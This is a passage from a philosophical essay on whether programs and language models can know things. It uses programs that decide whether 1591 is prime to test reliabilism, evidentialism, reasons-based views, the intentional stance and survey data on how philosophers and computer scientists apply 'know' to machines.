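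But Sally did her own reading, whereas the lookup program tested nothing itself. Sanford Goldberg has extended reliabilism to cover what people learn from one another. He imagines an informant whose belief falls just short of being justified, and a listener who accepts it on the informant's word. The listener handles the testimony properly, but Goldberg denies that the listener knows, because the informant's belief was not justified. If the process that produces a belief can include other people in this way, the lookup program's "no" has the epistemic standing of the tests that somebody once carried out, which an answer from the list filled in by lucky coin tosses lacks.

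### Which process to count

That verdict assumed one description of the process, and reliabilists have had great trouble saying which description is right. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, point out that the events leading to a particular belief happen only once, so they have no rate of success. Only a type of process has one, and every series of events belongs to countless types. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. Her process belongs to the types "using one's eyes", "identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves" and "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction" (the window), which differ widely in reliability.

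The same is true of the lookup program. On any one occasion it is doing all of these things:

- reading an answer from a file;
- reading an answer from a list of primes;
- reading an answer from this list;
- reading entry 1591 of this list.

Files in general are full of errors, but entry 1591 is right and will be right every time. With the lucky list, whether the program counts as knowing depends only on how we describe its method. "Reading an answer from this list" never leads to error, so the program counts as knowing under that description. It doesn't if the method is "reading an answer from a list filled in by tossing coins", which leads to error half the time.

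Conee and Feldman require any solution to be a general rule, since choosing types case by case explains nothing. They compare a theory that does this to the claim that races are won by "the suitable type" of horse. The rule must also give plausible verdicts and stay true to reliabilism. A theory with only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, might give good verdicts, but it would explain them by evidence rather than reliability. They think the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

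One proposal is to classify belief-forming processes the way people ordinarily do. Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* in which a character reaches a conclusion, and asked how the character came to believe it. For twelve of the sixteen prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a second experiment, ratings of how reliable a character's process was correlated closely with ratings of how justified the belief was. These results are decent evidence that people share a way of classifying processes. The proposal helps less with lookup tables, because people would presumably say that the program "looked it up" whether the list was carefully compiled or correct by luck.

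James Beebe and Jack Lyons have proposed classifying processes by the algorithm that carries them out. Lyons adds the conditions that systematically affect how the algorithm performs, such as the light or how the person's attention is distributed. Programs should be ideal cases for this proposal, since somebody has written down their algorithms, and it does separate looking up from testing. But the same search routine can run on a good list or a bad one. If the list counts as part of the algorithm, each list gets its own type, and a list that is correct by luck counts as perfectly reliable. If the list counts only as input, the routine is conditionally reliable, and we must still ask where the entries came from. The second reading gives more sensible results, but it implies that two identical files can differ in whether they support knowledge, and that nobody could discover the difference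 by inspecting them.

Goldman has more recently questioned whether anyone needs to name the exact type. He describes Henry, who watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. Henry can reasonably conclude that she is using some reliable method even if he can't describe it. Someone who checks a program on a thousand numbers is in a similar position and may be entitled to trust the program. But the record alone doesn't show how far the reliability extends. A lookup program whose list ends at ten billion will do as well as the testing program up to that point and then fail on the next number. With a language model, it may be unclear whether even two wordings of one question should be grouped together when judging reliability, since the model may answer them differently.

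### The clairvoyant and Truetemp

Even if the generality problem were solved, a second objection is that a belief can come from a thoroughly reliable process and still seem to fall short of knowledge. In Laurence BonJour's 1980 example, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it, or for or against such powers in general. One day he comes to believe, through this power, that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour argues that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no grounds for that belief. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to dismiss the thought as a hunch.

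Keith Lehrer's example is closer to the case of a computer. A man called Truetemp has what he thinks is routine brain surgery. Without telling him, the surgeon attaches a very accurate thermometer to his scalp and connects it to a device in his brain that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp later finds himself thinking that it is 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without ever checking. The belief is true, as are all the beliefs he forms in this way. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, because Truetemp has no idea that his information is correct.

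Truetemp's situation resembles that of the testing program. In both cases, a mechanism designed by someone else produces a right answer, and whoever or whatever gives the answer has no information about how reliable the mechanism is. The inventor could explain why the device works, and a mathematician could explain why the test does, but neither Truetemp nor the program has those explanations. Lehrer's verdict suggests that the program lacks knowledge if it corresponds to Truetemp himself. But the program could instead correspond to the device, and then we learn little from the case, because Lehrer was asking about the patient and not his implant.

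The choice also affects Goldman's reply, which is that Norman has evidence against his own belief. Norman should reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now, because his unexplained hunches would keep turning out to be right. He hasn't noticed this, so he should distrust this hunch. Truetemp likewise has strong reason to think he is an ordinary man, who couldn't feel the temperature to half a degree. On this view, the reliable process would have justified the belief if other evidence hadn't undermined it. Beddor tests this with Baby Norman, who is also clairvoyant and correctly believes that his father is in the kitchen. A baby has had no chance to collect evidence against clairvoyance. Beddor is inclined to say that the baby's belief is justified, and at least finds it in a better epistemic position than the adult's.

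The testing program is like the baby in that it stores no information about what programs can usually do, so nothing it holds counts against its answer. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text, including accounts of the mistakes that language models make, so it may be closer to the adult Norman. If Goldman is right, the simpler program could have the better claim to know, other things being equal.

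Lyons argues instead that Norman's and Truetemp's powers have the wrong kind of origin. He holds that a belief not based on conscious inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints, as human vision did. Neither an implant nor a hand-written program meets this requirement, though one could argue that a trained neural network does. Beddor offers the counterexample of Noramoon, who was born without the clairvoyance her species evolved. An hour after her birth, exposure to radioactive waste gives her a power even more reliable than her relatives'. He thinks her beliefs are as justified as theirs, but allows that other readers may disagree. The analogous result for programs would be that if two of them ran the same steps on every number, only the one that acquired its steps by training could know anything, which seems hard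 to defend.

BonJour's argument relies on a contrast between how a belief looks from the believer's own standpoint and the process that produced it. Wallis argues in *Internalism and Irrationality* that the two are not easy to separate. The contrast may not apply to programs, since it is unclear whether the testing program has a standpoint from which its answer could look like a hunch.

### Animals, children and reflective knowledge

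Reliabilists can also object that requiring self-assessment would rule out too much knowledge. A dog knows where its bowl is, and a two-year-old knows that her mother is in the room, though neither can judge whether sight is reliable. If knowing required a justified opinion about one's own methods, animals and small children would know nothing, and adults would know much less than they think. Someone who denies that the testing program has knowledge because it can't assess its own method needs to explain why the child does have knowledge.

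Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge, animal and reflective. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, if one gust blows it off course and another blows it back. The shot is apt only if it hits because of the archer's skill. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is correct because the believer exercised a competence, a disposition to get such things right. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt grasp of the fact that one's belief is apt. A child can have animal knowledge that her mother is in the room. An adult who also understands that she is seeing clearly in good light has both grades.

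Truetemp could then have animal knowledge of the temperature at most, which would explain why people are torn about him. The testing program seems to be a candidate for animal knowledge too. Its "no" is correct because it ran a sound test, whereas the program that always prints "no" is correct because 1591 happens not to be prime. But Sosa describes a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, and it is doubtful that a program tries to do anything. Fierro and colleagues set a stricter condition when they adapt virtue theories to language models. They require that what causes the model's belief be "motivated only by truthfulness", and they leave open how anyone could test for that. On a weaker reading, a competence would require only a function, not trying. A fuel gauge's function is to show the fuel level because somebody designed it to do that, and the testing program's function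 is to identify primes for the same reason.

To have reflective knowledge as well, a program would need some way of checking itself. Printing "my test never errs" wouldn't be enough, since that sentence would itself have to be the product of a competence. Some checks can't reveal errors. Jonathan Vogel imagines Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many readings she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Her procedure could never have shown that the gauge was wrong. A lookup program that checked its answer by consulting entry 1591 again would have the same problem, but it could catch a mistake by multiplying 37 by 43.

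### Evidence

Evidentialism, the main rival to reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing something at a given time if and only if that person's total evidence at the time supports it. Conee and Feldman are its best-known defenders. Most evidentialists are internalists, who think that justification depends only on what is in, or accessible to, the person's own mind. Reliabilists are externalists, who think that facts outside the mind can also count. BonJour grants that externalists may have some conception of knowledge, but insists that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion" (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*).

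When the testing program prints its answer, it has a result that supports that answer. Suppose it raises 2 to the power 1590, divides by 1591 and gets a remainder of 471. The seventeenth-century mathematician Pierre de Fermat discovered that dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p leaves a remainder of 1 for every odd prime p, so 471 proves that 1591 is not prime. (A remainder of 1 would not have proved that it was prime, so a program that never errs has to check more than this.) But the program doesn't contain Fermat's theorem, only an instruction to print "no" if the remainder is anything but 1.

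Juan Comesaña describes a trainee doctor in a similar position. A patient has symptoms that only one disease can cause, but the trainee hasn't done the reading and doesn't know of the connection. The symptoms guarantee that the patient has the disease, yet it seems wrong to say that they give the trainee evidence for it. If that is right, 471 doesn't give the program evidence either. The factoring program does somewhat better, because having a pair of factors is close to the definition of not being prime, but someone still has to supply that definition.

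Evidentialists must explain what it is to possess evidence. Defining it as whatever the person can access doesn't work if access just means being in a position to know or justifiably believe. They also have to explain why Norman has no evidence, even if, as Beddor asks us to suppose, each clairvoyant belief comes with a special ringing in his ears, a mental state that occurs only when the belief is true. Comesaña now explains support using a probability that he doesn't try to reduce to frequencies or objective chances. This handles the trainee and the ringing, but it gives up on defining justification in terms that a naturalist or an engineer could measure.

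Experiments can test one part of evidentialism on a language model, namely whether its confidence follows the quality of its evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two OpenAI models from 2024 questions with various kinds of evidence attached. For arithmetic word problems, one kind was a worked solution with faulty reasoning but the right final number. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was 0.74 with no evidence, 0.998 with a correct solution and 0.988 with a faulty one, so its confidence barely depended on whether the reasoning was sound. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 95% with the correct solution, and to 84% with the faulty one. GPT-4o, tested on only 200 questions, distinguished between the two better. Its confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.83 when it saw faulty reasoning, and it gave the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 97% after a correct solution.

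An evidentialist would say that GPT-3.5 was often right without being justified, because the argument it was given didn't support its answer. Both models are now old, and a model's stated confidence may not match any internal state, so the figures are no guide to current systems. But they show why accuracy is a poor measure of justification, since giving a model the right number along with a bad argument improves its score.

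### Parrots, thermometers and the space of reasons

David Armstrong, an early reliabilist, used the thermometer as a model of knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that a belief can reliably indicate the truth just as a thermometer reading reliably indicates the temperature. Other philosophers use the thermometer as their standard example of something that responds correctly without knowing anything.

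Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and others can challenge them. To know that a tie is green, a person who reports its color must reliably report green things and must also know that such reports are reliable. Truetemp fails the second condition, and so does a small child. Sellars accepted that a child's first correct reports are not knowledge, although the child may later know that they were correct.

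Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that having a thought requires taking part in giving and asking for reasons. We could train a parrot to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red, so that it sorts objects as well as any person. A person who says the same words knows that something red is coloured, that it isn't green, and that if it is a traffic light, drivers should stop. The parrot draws no such inferences, so Brandom concludes that it doesn't even have the thought that the thing is red, and therefore can't know it. To have the thought, it would have to treat some claims as following from others, and withdraw a claim when it couldn't defend it.

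Brandom allows that someone can sometimes know a thing without being able to give a reason for it. A skilled worker might sort newly hatched chicks by sex and know which are male, yet be unable to say how. Brandom denies only that everyone could be like that about everything. His standard therefore applies to the knower as a whole, so someone who can give and assess reasons in other cases can know some things without a reason. This lets him distinguish the chick-sorter from the thermometer, which reliabilists find difficult to do.

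The lookup program and the testing program are like the parrot. Either will print "no" for 1591, but neither can infer anything from it, such as that 1591 has a factor no larger than 39. A language model can readily write that red things are coloured and not green, so it does much better than the parrot, at least in text. The next question is whether it keeps to what it has said. Under one definition that Fierro and colleagues propose, a model believes a statement only if it is also confident of everything that follows from the statement and of nothing that contradicts it. Hardly anyone meets this standard, since a person who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. Another of their definitions requires only the relevant consequences, which is closer to what people expect of each other.

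A reliable way of forming beliefs can also be closed to reasons. In another of Beddor's examples, Dina sees a red sculpture and believes that it is red. A museum employee then tells her, mistakenly, that the sculpture is white and lit by hidden red lights. Most people judge that Dina is no longer justified in her belief, although her eyes were working perfectly. The testing program can't be in Dina's position, because if a mathematician types in an objection, the program either ignores it or rejects it as not being a number. For a procedure that never errs, this is the best policy for getting true answers. A reliabilist can count it as a strength, while someone who follows Sellars will see it as the reason the program isn't the kind of thing that can know.

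### When a trace is a program's reason

Some theories hold that knowing an answer requires having a reason for it. On these theories, a program's trace could supply that reason only if the trace, or what it records, exists when the program answers, and only if it supports the answer and the answer is based on it.

Philosophers distinguish propositional justification, which requires only that the evidence support the belief, from doxastic justification, which also requires that the belief be based on that evidence. Ingrid had only propositional justification, because she ignored her evidence and trusted the black cat.

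The factoring program meets all three conditions. It finds that 37 divides 1591, this shows that 1591 is not prime, and the program would have moved on to the next divisor if the remainder had not been zero. If the program instead ran the primality test first, returned "no", and then searched for factors to print, it would display the same line, "no, it is 37 times 43". The factors would support the answer just as well, but the answer would no longer be based on them, so this program would be like Ingrid. The lookup program's answer is based on the list entry, which supports the answer only if the list is trustworthy, and the program has no evidence about whether it is.

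A language model writes its reasoning steps before its answer, and a reader can check whether they support it, but finding out whether the answer rests on them takes experiments. Fierro and colleagues overlook this third condition, that the answer rests on the reasons, in one of their definitions. They count a model's true belief as justified if the model is "partially interpretable", meaning that it can supply a rationale, possibly by ad hoc methods, such as a chain of thought. But being able to supply a rationale, even an excellent one, doesn't show that the belief rests on it.

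As with the spilled tea, a causal link isn't quite enough. Goldman's Arthur starts from two justified beliefs that imply a third, but he reasons so confusedly that he reaches the third by accident. A program could do the same if it divided 1591 by 37, got 43, and printed "no" because 43 is odd. The number 43 would have helped cause a true answer, but not because it is a factor.

Comesaña points out that anyone who relies on basing faces a version of the generality problem. The answer could be described as based on the division by 37, on all twelve divisions, or on several thousand processor instructions. Each description is correct, but only some mention anything that looks like a reason. So evidentialists can't dismiss reliabilism for failing to say which process counts, since they must also say which description of the basis counts.

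### The tortoise and the taking condition

If Arthur's confused route doesn't count as reasoning, what does the right route have that his lacks? A natural thought is that the reasoner must see that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, that this can't simply mean accepting one more premise. His own example comes from Euclid, but the argument works as well with 1591:

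- A: A number that is the product of two smaller whole numbers is not prime.
- B: 1591 is the product of 37 and 43.
- Z: 1591 is not prime.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles tells him that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too and has Achilles write it down as C, but he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, which becomes D. They can keep adding premises forever without the Tortoise drawing the conclusion.

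The usual conclusion is that a rule of inference can't function as just another statement on the list, because at some point the reasoner has to act on it. A computer file containing A, B, C and any number of further statements prints nothing until a processor runs some program on it, and that program must carry out at least one step without first looking it up as a statement. Similarly, adding a sentence to a reasoning trace to say that the last step follows makes the text longer, but the process that produces the model's answer from the text is still not part of the text.

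In *What Is Inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian asks what acting on a rule must involve to count as reasoning. He proposes the taking condition, under which someone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. He wants to exclude cases such as a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the man isn't inferring anything.

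Taking is hard to define. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like Carroll's C, and the reasoner still needs a further step to reach the conclusion. If it is only a disposition to move from certain kinds of premises to certain kinds of conclusions, the gloomy man has it too. Boghossian looks for a middle position in the idea of following a rule rather than merely conforming to one, and he is willing to leave that idea unanalysed. Critics reply that children and animals seem to make inferences without having any notion of support.

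The testing program moves from 471 to "no", but nothing in it represents 471 as supporting that answer. Storing the sentence "471 supports 'no'" would start the Tortoise's regress again. The program meets the condition on the weak reading, where a disposition is enough, as would a thermostat, but it doesn't meet the condition on the strong reading. It is a further question whether the programmer's understanding could count, as the surgeon's might for Truetemp. It seems more natural to say that the programmer reasoned once about every number and that the program applies the result.

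Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, denies that language models reason. He describes a model as a fixed mathematical function that takes the text so far and gives probabilities for the next token. He argues that any logic in its output comes from regularities in its training data, because the training enforces no logical rules. He proposes measuring how closely a model conforms to a rule, such as the rule that Q follows from "if P then Q" and P. The model conforms if it gives the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, whenever the premises appear, even when they are reworded without changing their logic.

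This measurement would be useful, but it doesn't answer Boghossian's question. The testing program obeys its rules with δ equal to zero, but that doesn't mean it takes one thing to support another. People constantly make mistakes, and we don't conclude that they never reason. The fixed-function description doesn't settle the question either, because it fits any machine with a finite memory whose next state depends only on its present one, whether the machine runs a sound proof procedure or strings words together at random. Højer also suggests replacing "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistician's sense of passing from data to a prediction. Language models clearly infer in that sense, as do weather forecasting programs, but Boghossian means something far more demanding by "inference".

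People may not meet his condition very often. Someone who works through the twelve divisions with a pencil usually writes down the answer without stopping to consider whether a remainder of zero supports "not prime". But if a friend asked why the remainder mattered, she could probably explain, and if the friend convinced her that it didn't, she would cross the answer out. If taking amounts to no more than this ability, it depends on how a reasoner would respond when challenged. A language model can respond to such a challenge, unlike the testing program, but the explanation it writes may not describe what produced the answer.

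## How the word "know" is applied to machines

Philosophers usually decide what knowledge requires and then ask whether a program meets those requirements. Another approach is to start from how people talk. Engineers say that a server knows which users are logged in, and a driver might say that her phone thinks she is still in the car park. These remarks usually help listeners, but people disagree about whether they are true or only convenient.

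### Thermostats with beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. By this standard, even a thermostat has beliefs. It can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and knowing which one it believes lets someone predict what the heating will do.

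We can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy later compared leaving out such simple cases to starting the number system at two because nobody needs numbers to count one thing or none. He thought ascribing beliefs was most straightforward for simple machines whose structure we know, and most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

McCarthy also argued that ascribing beliefs to a program is useful even when we have its complete text and could in principle work out everything it will do. A simulation might be a billion times too slow, he noted, and we often can't observe the program's current state. Ascribing beliefs can also support general statements that no finite number of simulations would establish, and it can make faults easier to find. If the lookup program wrongly prints "yes" for 1591, an engineer who says "it thinks 1591 is prime" will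 go straight to that entry in the list, without reading the search routine line by line.

McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and refuses to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". On his view, a thermostat can have beliefs about the room without having beliefs about its beliefs. Brandom would say the thermostat has no beliefs because, like a parrot, it draws no inferences.

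McCarthy answers the question of whether such beliefs are real by arguing that some concepts have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees, then watch a film of the fall and agree that he would have. They can settle this because they share a theory of skiing in which the knees can change while everything else stays the same. A full physical description of the slope might contain no such separate parts. On this view, beliefs belong to a theory of the machine in the same way.

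### The intentional stance

From 1971, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea, the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. This is much easier than predicting the move from the program's code or the voltages in the computer's circuits.

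One objection to Dennett's intentional stance is that a description can be useful without being true. Navigators get good results by pretending that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth. The stance also seems too easy to apply. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines someone who says that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but Dennett replies that we already knew that, so attributing beliefs to it gives us no new predictive power.

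That answer deals with the lectern but not with the stars. Dennett addressed the more general objection in *Real Patterns* (1991). He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, even if the description gets some details wrong. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. The rules describe only cells, but someone who tracks gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell, and someone who ignores them would miss a real regularity. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in this sense.

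The lookup program's answers contain a real pattern of this kind. The full list is very long, but "yes for primes and no for everything else" describes all of it. That description also fits the testing program's answers, and it would fit a list that someone happened to fill in correctly by tossing coins. Dennett's reply gives us a reason to take talk of a program's beliefs seriously, but it doesn't help us decide which true beliefs are knowledge, because a pattern is equally real whether it came about by testing or by luck.

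### Knowledge in distributed systems

Computer scientists who study distributed systems, in which several processors work together by sending messages, use "know" with an exact definition. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses introduced it in the 1980s, and they set it out with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi in the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). A component's local state is everything it currently has stored. A global state consists of the local states of all the components, together with anything else that matters, such as messages still on their way. Then:

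A component of a system knows that a statement is true if and only if the statement is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the component's own state is the same as it is now.

Suppose processor A stores a bit, either 0 or 1, and always sends B one message containing it. The network may lose the message, and B sends nothing back. Once the time for delivery has passed, there are four possible global states:

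| A's bit | What happens to the message | B's local state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | arrives | received 0 |
| 0 | goes missing | received nothing |
| 1 | arrives | received 1 |
| 1 | goes missing | received nothing |

If B has received 1, only one row fits its local state, and A's bit is 1 in that row, so B knows that A's bit is 1. If B has received nothing, two rows fit, and A's bit differs between them, so B doesn't know the bit. B does know that the message went missing, because it went missing in both rows. A never knows whether B knows the bit, because for each value of the bit, the message arrived in one row and went missing in the other.

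If B sends an acknowledgement and A receives it, A knows that B knows the bit. But the network may lose the acknowledgement too, so B doesn't know whether A received it. Halpern and Moses proved that A and B never reach common knowledge of the bit over such a network, however many messages they exchange. Common knowledge means that both know the bit, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This matters to engineers because some kinds of coordination require common knowledge.

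The definition does not require B to answer questions, so B could be a single memory cell with no way to print anything. B does not have to reason either, because whoever analyses the system compares the rows. As in reliabilism, the test is whether B's state could occur without the fact, and B does not need to have reasons. The result depends on which global states the analyst counts as possible. If a fault could turn a 0 into a 1 on the way, B would not know the bit after receiving 1, even if no fault occurred.

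The definition also makes a component know every logical consequence of what it knows. If φ is true in every row that fits B's local state, and φ implies ψ, then ψ is true in all those rows too. Fierro and colleagues list the corresponding principle among the standard axioms for the logic of knowledge, where it is known as axiom K:

K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)

Here Kφ means that the component knows φ, and the arrow means "if … then". Under another axiom, whatever a component knows is true. Under a third, if a component knows something, it knows that it knows it. The third axiom holds in the example because whether B knows something depends only on B's local state. So B knows that it knows, although it keeps no record of what it knows.

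This definition departs far from ordinary usage when applied to mathematical statements. B knows that 1591 is 37 times 43, even if B has received nothing, because that is true in every possible global state. For the same reason, a thermostat knows it too, and every component of every computer knows the factors of every two-hundred-digit number. This isn't a problem in the study of networks, where the open questions are about which messages arrived. But the definition can't distinguish the testing program from one that always prints "no". Distinguishing them would require some limit on the work it takes to reach a consequence, as in Aaronson's suggestion that knowing often means having an efficient method.

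### The dispute over language models

When people say that a thermostat or processor "knows" something, it matters little whether they mean the word literally. It matters more with language models because they converse, which inclines people to use the word in its full human sense. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the disputes about these models to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

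Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, accepts casual talk of what machines know, since nobody who talks this way about a watch takes it literally. He worries that people forget it is shorthand when they talk about language models. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Both say Burundi, and Alice might say that both knew. But Bob can look at a map, ask someone better informed or argue the matter out, while the model inside BOT only predicts which words are likely to come next.

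Shanahan concludes that a bare model, meaning the trained network without the software around it, doesn't "really" know anything. Even if we say that it knows which words tend to follow others, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, a person can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", although those words don't state a fact.

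This example shows that knowing a fact about words is different from knowing a fact about countries. It doesn't show that a model that predicts the right word lacks the second kind of knowledge, since the model might use stored information about Africa to predict "Burundi". Shanahan considers this possibility and replies that, whatever mechanisms training produces, the bare model can't check its words against anything outside itself, and so can't be sensitive to their truth. He means this as a condition on having beliefs at all. It seems too strong as a condition on knowing any one fact, since a prisoner with no books or visitors still knows where Burundi is, but the prisoner has spent a lifetime checking what people say against the world.

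He thinks it makes sense to ask whether a whole system built on a language model has beliefs, and he doesn't rule out that some could. He denies them to BOT because it is only a simple conversational agent. A system that looks things up and corrects itself comes closer to his standard. He explains in a footnote that he uses "really" only to ask whether we still want to use a word for something after we learn more about how it works. He is happy to say that a model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and McCarthy was willing to ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books, so on that point the two differ mainly in wording.

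Cappelen and Dever understand how language models work, and in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they want to apply the word "know" to these models in its full sense. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", which can know, believe and desire things.

Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of objections to opposing arguments. Critics often say that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that it may well be autocomplete, but that doesn't make it "just" autocomplete, any more than a Van Gogh is just pigment suspended in oil. A more careful critic might add that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. They answer that nobody has shown this, and that a critic who excludes understanding and answering questions from "everything" has assumed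 what was to be proved. They also deny that a model's mistakes show it has no mind, because children make things up and give irrelevant answers, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

The objection to "just" applies to Shanahan's claim that all a bare model does at a fundamental level is predict sequences. It doesn't apply to his argument about checking words against the world, because that argument is about something the model lacks.

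Their positive argument starts from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. They deny that this is metaphor, loose talk or pretence. They then use connections among mental states, for example that answering implies knowing and knowing implies believing, to conclude that ChatGPT has a complete mind. One objection is that a model can't know anything because it has no justification. They reply that it has evidence that justifies its beliefs.

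The first connection is the weakest. A contestant who guesses right has answered a question without knowing the answer, and the lookup program also answers questions in the everyday sense of the word. If Cappelen and Dever mean a stronger sense, in which only something that knows can answer, then we can't simply observe that ChatGPT answers questions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* raises the related difficulty that people's judgments about chatbots already reflect a habit of treating them as human. An observer's report that the model understood the question may partly reflect that habit.

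The American philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a concept of knowledge designed for language models, as part of a taxonomy that runs from worms to machines. This concept may describe the models more accurately than the old one, but a model that has knowledge in the new sense could still lack it in the sense that Shanahan and his opponents were arguing about.

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal state is responsible for all the cases that the rule covers. A table with a separate entry for each case would not qualify, even if every entry agreed with the rule. The advantage of this definition is that researchers could test whether a model meets it by looking inside the model. However, having tacit knowledge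 of a rule isn't the same as knowing that a particular statement is true. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, avoids the issue by judging whether a model's claims are well supported without ascribing knowledge to it.

### What people say when asked

Fierro and colleagues put the question to philosophers and computer scientists in a short questionnaire, which they sent to mailing lists, research groups and contacts at other universities. Of the 105 people who replied, about half called themselves philosophers and 36% called themselves computer scientists.

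Respondents first read an invented story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated five statements about what it takes to know this, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). Each statement expressed a different definition of knowledge:

- **True belief.** 49% of philosophers disagreed, choosing 1 or 2, while 52% of computer scientists agreed, choosing 4 or 5.
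- **Justified true belief.** 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed.
- **Belief that results from intellectual virtue**, meaning roughly that it comes from aiming at the truth. 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed.
- **Belief that helps to make correct predictions.** 60% of philosophers disagreed, while computer scientists were divided.
- **Knowledge as a basic state** that can't be explained in terms of belief or justification. 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreed.

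The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now, and whether they could have it in theory:

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| They have knowledge now | 11% | 34% |
| They do not have it now | 54% | 31% |
| They could have it in theory | 24% | 55% |
| They could not have it in theory | 33% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists ruled out knowledge in everything that isn't human, although the phrase "non-human entities" could have made respondents think of animals such as dogs.

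The groups are small, so the 34% of computer scientists who credited language models with knowledge are about thirteen people, and the 11% of philosophers are about six. The respondents were volunteers and answered in 2024 or earlier, so their views may have changed as the models improved. The ratings of the definitions are also rough. Most philosophers think that Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, yet nearly half of those in the survey agreed with that definition. Some may have meant only that justification is necessary. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the statement about predictions misled people.

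They suggest that the two groups disagree about language models because each defines knowledge differently. A small test they ran shows how much the definition can matter. They asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, about platypuses. It said, as many people would, that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. Under the strict version of the true-belief definition, which requires consistency, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under the definition based on predictions, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. It also knows this under their version of justified true belief, because it gave correct reasons when asked to explain step by step.

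The general public may use "know" differently from either profession. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) asked 286 people how likely it was that a computer could ever become conscious, and how likely it was that one could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. On a scale where 3 meant "somewhat", the average answers were 2.28 for consciousness and 2.62 for moral intelligence. Neither question was about knowledge, and someone who doubts that computers could be conscious may still say that a satnav knows the way.

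Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that of two people who both call a chatbot conscious, one may be pretending and the other in earnest. The same must be true of people who say "it knows". A questionnaire could distinguish the two kinds of speaker by asking whether they would take the remark back on learning how the program works.

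Surveys are evidence about what knowing requires, because the meaning of "know" depends partly on how people use the word. They can't establish whether a particular program meets those requirements. Suppose most philosophers think that knowing requires aiming at the truth and that language models don't aim at it. The claim about language models is about how they work, and the philosophers could all be wrong about that. Researchers would learn more by describing the lookup, testing and factoring programs to people and asking which of the programs know that 1591 isn't prime.

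## What a yes/no procedure can show for its answer

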